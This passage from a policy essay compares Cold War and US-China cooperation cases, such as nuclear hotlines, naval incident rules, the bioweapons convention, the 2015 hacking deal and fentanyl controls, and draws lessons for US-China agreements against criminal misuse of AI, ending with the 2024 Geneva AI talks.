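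The pressure on South Africa was mostly Western, though people often describe it as joint. Moscow had no relations with the South African government, and NZPA reports that Moscow took no further part after a few more messages to Washington. The Soviet government also used its discovery for propaganda. On the day Christopher wrote the memo, the Soviet news agency, TASS, publicly accused the United States, other NATO countries and Israel of helping South Africa to build a bomb. The White House was still grateful, and officials said the exchange had eased relations between Washington and Moscow.

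The pressure also achieved less than the governments wanted. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* reports that American intelligence agencies judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. They were right, and South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and had started on a seventh when it ended the programme. South African officials later said the 1977 test would have been a rehearsal without the enriched uranium core. So the warning probably stopped a rehearsal and made the programme more secretive, but South Africa never carried out a full test.

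The episode is still an encouraging model for AI. The Soviet Union had information that Western countries lacked, but it needed them to influence South Africa. A similar situation could easily arise if Chinese investigators found a gang using an American company's model. They could tell Washington, and the company could then check its own records and close the accounts without Beijing's help. Because the claim would be easy to check, as it was in 1977, neither side would need to trust the other much.

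If the gang had downloaded the model, though, there would be no accounts to close. A gang also can't give diplomatic assurances or worry about its reputation at a conference. In 1977, American officials thought the nuclear issue would greatly increase the demands for action against South Africa at a conference against apartheid that opened in Lagos on 22 August.

Giving a warning can also put an intelligence source at risk. NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, thinks the Soviet Union probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa. Moscow's aim was to stop a hostile government from getting the bomb, and it might not have taken the same risk to protect an American bank.

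### Warning of accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Khrushchev announced the final settlement over Radio Moscow, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, or "hotline", for emergencies. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, and each government promised to deliver them promptly to its leader.

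The hotline had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to the ship and had no other purpose. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not why they were flying, so a short message was very useful.

The hotline agreement did not require either government to report anything. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which they signed in September 1971, did. It defined the events and the duties separately:

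| Event | What each government had to do |
|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other immediately. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it without damage |
| Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries | Notify the other immediately |
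| A planned missile launch will go beyond the country's own territory in the other's direction | Notify the other in advance |
| Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of being misread. Each government may also inform the other or ask for information |

The two governments also promised to maintain their own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as each thought necessary. They agreed to use the hotline as their main channel for urgent messages.

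The limits of the duty to report mattered in practice. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off before officers realised the mistake. Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later, after the story had reached the press. Washington had not clearly broken the agreement, because the computers had detected no unidentified objects, nobody had interfered with them, and each government decided for itself whether an event could create a risk of war. Wording like this makes it easy for a government to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure.

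The Soviet Union's record of disclosing nuclear accidents in 1986 was mixed. In April the Soviet government said nothing about the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. The 1971 agreement did not cover power stations. In October, after an explosion on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic, Mikhail Gorbachev quickly told President Reagan that there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. Public anger over Chernobyl may have influenced his decision to do so as much as the agreement did.

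In 1985, 14 years after the original agreement, the two governments signed an understanding that clarified their duty to consult when a nuclear incident involved terrorists or another unknown party. Of these arrangements, it is the most similar to a warning about AI misuse. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, because no such incident occurred.

A warning line carries over to AI fairly well, because neither government has to reveal much or give up any weapons. The difficulty is choosing what to report. A possible nuclear detonation is rare and unmistakably serious, whereas companies routinely detect criminals using AI. Requiring governments to report every case would bury the important ones, but if they had to report only "serious" cases, each would decide for itself what counts as serious.

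Communication lines also need upkeep. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) urged the Trump administration to revive its existing hotlines with Russia and China, more than 60 years after the first hotline was set up.

### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other, which could have started a battle that neither government wanted. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

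The United States proposed talks in 1968 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement with the Soviet Union in May 1972. The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other to avoid collisions, and not to manoeuvre in ways that would hinder the other side's formations. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots had to take the greatest care near the other side's ships and aircraft. Each country also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships.

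Under the agreement, the navies also reported incidents to each other through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. The officers brought photographs, charts and ships' logs, and met in private so that they could admit mistakes without embarrassing their governments. These reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, and the dispute that followed delayed that year's meeting by several months but did not end the annual reviews.

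Naval officers on both sides thought the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked. John Lehman, the American navy secretary and a critic of arms control, said in the mid-1980s that incidents were far fewer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the agreement, because the public statistics are patchy, the navies had no fixed definition of a serious incident, and relations were already improving in 1972. A better test came in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Some crews broke the rules, but there were no serious collisions and neither fleet fired on the other.

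The agreement didn't cover everything. Its rules did not apply to submerged submarines, and in 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier Kitty Hawk. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement applied to the high seas and could not settle whether the American ships had the right to be there.

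The rules worked partly because each side gave up little by following them and could easily check whether the other side did. A captain who stopped aiming guns at American ships did not make the Soviet navy any weaker, so $g$ was close to zero. The other crew saw any violation immediately and could photograph it. AI misuse has no real equivalent of these encounters, and a company can weaken a filter without anyone in the other country seeing it.

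The annual review is easier to copy. In response to American plans for an AI incident line, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Chan also recommends regular exchanges between emergencies. American and Chinese specialists could meet once a year to discuss how criminals had used AI models and which safeguards had failed. They would probably learn more from a few dozen ordinary cases than from one call in a crisis.

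### Locks for warheads

In 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on its allies' aircraft. Members of Congress who inspected the bases that year found that American control over the weapons had become dangerously weak. Engineers developed the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

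American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks on its nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech. The United States revealed that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but not how to build them. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is hard to say how much the American hints contributed, since Soviet leaders had always wanted tight control of their weapons.

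In the 1990s China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused. Relations with China were then much better than those with the Soviet Union had been two months after the Cuban crisis, and China had a far smaller arsenal. If political hostility explained the decisions, the United States would have helped China and refused the Soviet Union.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether a government shares safety technology with a rival depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, and the rival's engineers can do the rest. With a complex technology, much of the knowledge is in the engineers' experience, so the two sides' engineers have to work closely together, and secrets about the weapons may leak out. The first locks on nuclear warheads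 were fairly simple additions. By the 1990s American locks were deep inside the design, and the Clinton administration feared that explaining them would reveal too much about the warheads.

Ding's explanation fits these two decisions well, but the decisions also differed in other ways. In 1962 the United States volunteered a general idea, while in the 1990s China asked for technical help. Better relations may still be necessary for sharing complex technology, even if they are not enough.

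AI safeguards vary in the same way. An American official would need only a sentence to recommend removing dangerous virology from training data, and Chinese regulators have already proposed something similar. A system that watches millions of accounts for suspicious patterns is closer to the later locks, because explaining it properly would mean describing how the company's products work and how it catches people who copy its models.

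Sharing the details of AI safeguards also carries a risk that the locks did not, because a criminal who learns exactly what a filter looks for can reword the request, whereas a thief who knows that a warhead has a lock still needs the code. Governments can therefore share the general design of AI safeguards more safely than the details, even when both sides are sincere.

### Did parity make agreement possible?

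Nuti attributes the American shift towards cooperation in the 1960s largely to the Soviet Union's gradual approach to strategic parity. On this account, Washington and Moscow cooperated on proliferation because each could destroy the other. While the United States was almost safe from attack, it could risk sharing nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, preventing war became more important than pleasing allies, and a growing number of nuclear powers looked much more dangerous.

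The dates fit this only loosely. The table's estimates of the two stockpiles come from Norris and Kristensen's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2010* (2010), rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Step | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Speech about warhead locks | 26,000 | 3,000 |
| 1963 | Hotline | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30,000 | 9,000 |
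| 1971 | Agreement on nuclear accidents | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 27,000 | 14,000 |
| 1977 | Warning about South Africa | 26,000 | 23,000 |

The United States had seven or eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when it disclosed the idea of locks and agreed to the hotline. Even in 1968 it had about three times as many. Parity in warheads cannot have been necessary for these steps. But by 1962 both countries were vulnerable, because even the much smaller Soviet arsenal could have killed millions of Americans.

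Parity probably mattered more when the superpowers limited their own forces. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which was then far behind, rejected it. The two sides agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up and in some categories moved ahead. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, but it loses nothing by learning that the other side's missile went off by accident.

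Parity is also a poor explanation for what happened after the Cold War. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the two-superpower world "supercharge[d]" American efforts against proliferation. A country that wanted the bomb had more opportunities to evade pressure from two superpowers than it had when only the United States was left. So one dominant power may sometimes enforce rules better than two equal ones. But the United States does not dominate AI in this way, and it has no obvious way to force Chinese developers to keep their weights private.

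Agreements often came soon after a scare. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, the naval talks followed collisions and near misses, and the nuclear suppliers met because of India's nuclear test. Détente, the general improvement in relations around 1970, is another possible cause of the agreements of 1971 and 1972. With so few cases, nobody can fully separate the effects of the scares from those of détente, especially since growing Soviet power contributed to both.

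For AI, this suggests that the size of the American lead matters less for talks about misuse than Bessent's remarks imply. Criminals could use either country's models to attack banks in both. The lead would matter much more if the two governments later discussed limits on their own most powerful AI, because Beijing would then have the same reason to refuse a freeze that the Soviet Union had when it was behind.

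Coe and Vaynman's theory covers a world with two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to Maddux and Macdonald, asks whether China, as a rising power, would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union had helped to write the nuclear rules and had allies of its own to restrain. Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong already worry that the United States will define the rules for AI by itself.

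### Materials, owners, numbers and suppliers

The nuclear agreements had physical advantages that agreements on AI would lack. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are extremely hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can weigh a country's stock and ask where any missing material went. An AI model can be copied without anything going missing. Training a frontier model does require a huge number of scarce chips, but an attacker only has to run the model, which takes far fewer.

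The United States and the Soviet Union could also count each other's weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and the 1972 freeze on launchers depended on this. The United States and China could count each other's AI data centres in much the same way, but they would learn almost nothing about whether the models inside refused to help criminals. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that are much harder to count, never got an inspection system.

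The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads and warships, so when the two navies agreed to stop aiming guns at each other, their commanders could give the order. American AI companies own their models, and the US government currently relies mainly on voluntary commitments from them. The Chinese government has more power over its developers, but it also wants them to win users abroad. Either government could therefore promise a safeguard in good faith and fail to deliver it.

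AI compares most favourably with nuclear technology in its number of suppliers. Seven countries were enough to start the nuclear suppliers' group, and the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between them could cover most of the supply on the day a model is released. After that, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can pass it on. A criminal can start using such a model on the day of its release, whereas India needed almost 14 years to get from a working Canadian reactor to a nuclear test, which gave suppliers time to notice the danger, even though they failed to act on it.

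## Have weaker agreements, and earlier US-China ones, held?

The Cold War agreements were mostly about weapons that governments owned and could often count. AI models are more like biology laboratories and chemical factories, which mostly do useful work but can be misused by a few people. Governments have made promises about these too, with less success. The United States and China have also made promises to each other about hacking, drugs and phone calls between their militaries, and some held much better than others.

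### A ban without inspectors

Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Members promised never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins, except in types and amounts justified by peaceful work such as making vaccines. They also promised to destroy any weapons they already had. The treaty provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

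The United States had no biological weapons programme left to give up, because President Nixon had ended it in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons.

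A programme of that size stayed hidden partly because its equipment looked ordinary. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine or a pesticide can also grow anthrax, and satellite images cannot show what is in them. The Soviet Union also relied on plants that could start mass production if war came, so it did not need a huge stockpile that a spy might find.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials lied about the cause, blaming tainted meat, which can also transmit anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, found the explanation plausible after hearing from Soviet doctors in the 1980s. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military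 was responsible. Meselson's team then mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The best evidence about the wider programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, including a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts had had time to clean up and gave innocent explanations. So inspections might not have been enough either, at least if they had to be announced in advance.

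Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured abandoned American facilities. The United States had kept its promise for almost 20 years without giving people like Alibek the confidence that cooperation requires in the assurance game.

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could easily make the same objection.

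The Soviet case is a strong warning about promises that cover what happens inside a company or laboratory, because a data centre training a model to write exploits looks like any other. It is a weaker warning about safeguards against criminals, for two reasons. First, the Soviet government wanted the weapons, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing wants a gang to have them, so neglect is a more likely problem than a large secret programme. Second, anyone can test a released model, whereas outsiders could not test what Soviet facilities were making.

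### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

For years American officials accused Chinese military hackers of stealing designs and trade secrets from American companies. A week before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, President Obama called this theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* and the White House fact sheet that the law firm Akin Gump quotes in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, the two presidents agreed on the following:

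- Neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to help its companies compete.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious hacking, and would cooperate in investigating cybercrime from its territory.
- Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded.

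They also agreed on a hotline for problems that came up in handling these requests. The promise about theft left both governments free to spy on each other for national security, even though hackers whom American officials linked to China had just taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government.

The best public data on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found that these groups had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them American, between early 2013 and mid-2016. The number of active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to "just a handful" by mid-2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* A Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage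 Plummets in U.S.* (2016), put the fall at 90% in two years and presented it as a sign that Beijing was keeping its word.

The timing does not fit that conclusion well, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

Other things could explain the decline. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to those charges when he discussed the subject with MIT Technology Review. The charges fit the timing of the decline better than the agreement does. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers, and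 by September the press reported that he was about to use it against Chinese companies.

Xi, meanwhile, was reorganising the Chinese military and bringing its hackers under tighter control. His campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use the state's computers to earn money on the side. These changes might have reduced commercial hacking even if the United States had done nothing.

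The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, mostly on its customers' networks. After a 2014 report exposed the tools that one group had used for years, the group replaced some of them with ones that were harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that the company's report did not prove the deal was working.

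In the nine months after the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It is hard to say whether any of these break-ins violated the agreement, because that depended on what the thief meant to do with the files. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, which could help either the Chinese military or a Chinese competitor. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar problem, since it depended on what a laboratory meant to do with its bacteria.

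The talks themselves went reasonably well. China sent senior officials to the second round in June 2016 even though the American secretary of homeland security had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando. According to NDTV, an Obama administration official told reporters the round had been productive but would not say China was fully complying.

In November 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking American companies to steal intellectual property and supporting such theft, according to FashionNetwork, a trade news site. The finding was not neutral, because the November report defended the trade war, which an earlier report from the same office had set off, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Accuses China of Failing to Alter Trade Practices* (2018). But a month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies in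 at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Some of the hacking had probably moved from the military to more careful hackers.

The agreement most likely reinforced a decline that other pressures had started, and the effect lasted two or three years at most. The threat of sanctions helped at first, but by late 2018 the United States had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, so Beijing had less to lose by cheating.

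### Fentanyl

Fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller about 50 times as strong as heroin, is the nearest case to AI misuse because the two governments were trying to stop private people from misusing legal goods. Private Chinese chemical traders began mailing it to American drug dealers in 2012, and the State Department has said that it has no evidence of the Chinese government directing the shipments. The chemicals that go into fentanyl come from an industry that also supplies medicines, plastics and pesticides.

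#### The 2019 controls

China had been banning fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, and chemists could evade each ban by slightly altering the molecule. After years of American diplomacy, China banned the whole class in May 2019, defining it by chemical structure. Felbab-Brown (2025), in *The Fentanyl Crisis*, says China hoped the United States would in return end the tariffs from President Trump's first term.

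The ban achieved its aim. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States came from China. Since 2019 they have found almost none coming directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). American rules requiring foreign postal services to send parcel details in advance may have helped. Mexican cartels were already making fentanyl, so some of the trade might have moved to Mexico anyway.

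The ban did not reduce the supply of fentanyl in the United States. The cartels made more of it in Mexico, mostly from precursor chemicals they bought from Chinese sellers. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

Similarly, an AI agreement could make online services refuse every dangerous request and still fail to limit misuse if attackers could switch to open-weight models.

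#### Suspension and return

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on drugs and several other subjects, including help with criminal cases. China's announcement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), does not claim that the drug talks had failed or that either side had broken a promise in them. The talks were something Beijing could withdraw in response to the visit. Felbab-Brown dates the breakdown of real cooperation to 2021, however, so there was not much left to suspend.

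Cooperation resumed when President Biden met Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Felbab-Brown later told a Senate committee that China's main motive was to stabilise relations with the United States. A joint working group first met in January 2024. China controlled three more fentanyl precursors that September and another two in July 2025, which completed the list that international rules require.

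In early 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods over fentanyl. Felbab-Brown expected large tariffs to "eviscerate" the cooperation. China retaliated at first. But in October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed that China would further restrict exports of precursor chemicals in exchange for lower tariffs, according to War on the Rocks. The next month China began requiring permits to export 13 precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

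In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariffs. China could then have relaxed its controls on fentanyl-making chemicals, but Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026) reports that it extended them to 16 chemicals in May and 18 in September. Each extension came around the time of a Trump-Xi meeting, so Beijing was probably still using the controls to win goodwill.

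Police cooperation has also produced arrests. In May 2026 American officials gave China information on two suspects. Chinese police linked them to a case they were already investigating and arrested 21 people in August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Two Americans had allegedly bought chemicals from the network to make drugs for prisoners. After an American tip in 2023, a court in Wuhan sentenced a father to six years and his son to five and a half for selling controlled chemicals abroad. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) also reports that the two countries worked with the United Arab Emirates to break up nine online fraud centres and catch 276 suspects.

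Xinhua, a state news agency, has every reason to choose flattering cases. But these cases are close to how a useful AI warning would work. One country names a suspect, and the other checks the claim and makes the arrests itself.

#### Did it save lives?

Deaths from synthetic opioids fell to about 37,400 in 2025, 52% below the peak and roughly the same as in 2019. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) suggest that a sudden shortage of fentanyl may explain much of this fall. They used American and Canadian government data and drug users' discussions on Reddit. Deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, although its drug policies are very different from American ones. Driscoll (2026), summarising the research for the University of Maryland, says restrictions on precursors in China were the most likely cause of the shortage.

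Others are less sure that reduced supply explains the drop in fentanyl overdose deaths. More Americans were also carrying naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and more were getting treatment. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, considers a supply shock plausible but says the evidence does not settle whether China reduced American deaths.

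Even if Chinese restrictions caused the shortage, the talks cannot have started it. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before the two presidents met and while official cooperation was still suspended. Beijing might have acted for its own reasons, or to prepare for the meeting. The later controls may well have helped prolong the shortage.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the arrangement. The State Department called China's enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025 and said China had often not acted against companies selling unlisted chemicals. Traffickers can also switch to new chemicals faster than officials can list them. Liu would therefore judge the cooperation by how many export permits China refuses and how many sellers it prosecutes or shuts down. Publishing lists of chemicals is much easier. Similarly, a government could announce a rule on testing AI models long before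 any developer delayed a release because of it.

Fentanyl is easier to control than AI in one important respect. A restriction that comes years late can still hurt a cartel, because the cartel uses up its chemicals and has to buy more, whereas someone who has downloaded a model never needs to go back to the supplier.

### Calls that nobody answered

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, but for hours American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls.

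The two defence ministries opened a telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

The equipment worked in 2023, so a better hotline would not have helped. One common explanation is that Chinese officials will not discuss a crisis until the top leadership has decided what to say, which can take hours or days. Another is that Beijing does not want to make American patrols near its coast feel safer, because the United States might then send more. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. In 1967, by contrast, Moscow could immediately use President Johnson's message about the aircraft heading for the USS Liberty.

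Military contacts have recovered since the meeting near San Francisco. In September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the two countries would set up new military channels (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). By July 2026 another Pentagon official was calling communication "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The American commander in the Pacific also held a first meeting, in Canada, with the head of China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, according to the Chinese portal China.com.

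When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Officials discussed crisis communication again on 2 and 3 November. Neither the American account (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026) nor the Chinese one (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026) mentions that the memorandum was signed.

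The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, and their officers reviewed them in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The Watch reports that Kurt Campbell, who was deputy secretary of state under Biden, wrote in 2025 that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road", which is a little too harsh given these agreements. The review meetings are the closest thing the two countries have to the annual US-Soviet naval meetings. But China cancelled them in 2022 over Taiwan, whereas the US-Soviet meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

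None of the new channels has faced a crisis like those of 2001 and 2023, so it is hard to know whether anyone would answer. Officials would need less courage to answer a call on an AI incident channel about a criminal gang, because it would not accuse their government of anything. If the attackers seemed to work for the Chinese military, the call would be as awkward as the one about the balloon.

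### Which promises held

The table compares these cases on four conditions that might help a promise to hold.

| Promise | Narrow? | Could the other side see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Safe from other quarrels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons (1972) | No, it depended on purpose | Rarely | Low | Mostly | The Soviet Union broke it for about 20 years |
| No commercial hacking (2015) | Fairly, but it depended on purpose | Sometimes | High at first | No | Theft fell, then continued |
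| Ban on all types of fentanyl (2019) | Yes | Yes, in seized parcels | Possible tariffs | Yes, as Chinese law | Direct shipments almost stopped |
| Talks on drugs | No | Partly | Possible tariffs | No | Suspended in 2022, resumed in 2023 |
| Military crisis lines | Yes | Yes, immediately | Low | No | Unanswered in 2001 and 2023 |

The table is weak evidence, because it covers only five cases and almost every cell is open to some dispute. The fentanyl ban is the only promise that clearly held, and the only one that comes close to meeting all four conditions. Being narrow is not enough by itself, since the promise to answer the telephone was very narrow and did not clearly hold.

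For an agreement to hold, a breach has to be visible and has to hurt the country that commits it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats a careful rival gains $g-5$. Suppose the rival catches it with probability $q$ and then makes it lose $F$. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once $qF$ is above $g-5$. If $g$ is 10 and $F$ is 50, a chance of being caught just above 10% is enough. If either $q$ or $F$ is close to zero, raising the other does little to deter cheating. Washington had plenty of ways to punish the Soviet Union for making anthrax but could not prove that it was doing so. With the balloon, everyone could see that China had refused the call, but China lost very little by refusing.

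The two countries have had the most trouble keeping cooperation separate from their other disputes. Brookings explains the 2022 suspension by saying that China makes help with law enforcement depend on its wider relations with other countries. Zha Daojiong, a Chinese scholar of international relations, argues in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations* that cooperation on drugs should stay the same whatever happens in trade. This is good advice, but Beijing has had little reason to follow it. Fentanyl kills mostly Americans, so China loses little by stopping cooperation and can use the drug talks as leverage in other disputes.

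Talks on AI misuse should be a little less likely to be suspended than the talks on drugs, because Chinese banks would also lose protection if the talks stopped. But that is only true if Beijing believes it gains from them. If they consist mainly of American requests, Beijing will be able to suspend them just as easily.

China's ban on fentanyl, however, stayed in force while the drug talks were suspended, and American authorities still found almost no fentanyl coming directly from China. Beijing can quickly cancel a meeting to punish Washington, but it has less reason to repeal a law that its own police and companies already follow, especially when repeal would bring back a trade it finds embarrassing. If each country wrote AI safeguards into its own rules while relations were good, those safeguards would therefore probably survive a crisis over Taiwan better than the talks that produced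 them.

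## What have the official AI talks produced since 2024?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both had acknowledged one session of the dialogue, but neither had announced that the channel was running. Much of the rest of the public record consists of one government's claims about what the other had agreed to.

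### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. They produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as a meeting for "setting up the table".

The two governments sent very different teams. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, and the agencies that usually handle AI in China, such as the science ministry and the internet regulator, had only a supporting role. Americans who wanted to compare ways of testing models would have had to start with diplomats whose main job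 was China's relations with the United States.

These choices reflected what each government wanted. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Beijing, according to Geopolitechs, saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. Chinese diplomats could therefore count the meeting itself as a success, while American specialists needed it to produce results.

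In Geneva, American officials raised the "misuse" of AI by China itself, probably including surveillance and disinformation, which is different from the misuse Bessent has talked about since. Two governments will find it much harder to cooperate against misuse when one is accusing the other of it. The Chinese team objected to American restrictions on AI chips. China also wanted the United Nations to make the rules for AI, which the United States declined to endorse.

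Both governments still called the talks constructive and wanted to continue them. They later agreed to hold a second round, but the next official AI talks took place 28 months after the first, under a different American president.

### Nuclear weapons in Lima, trade in Busan

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House said both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

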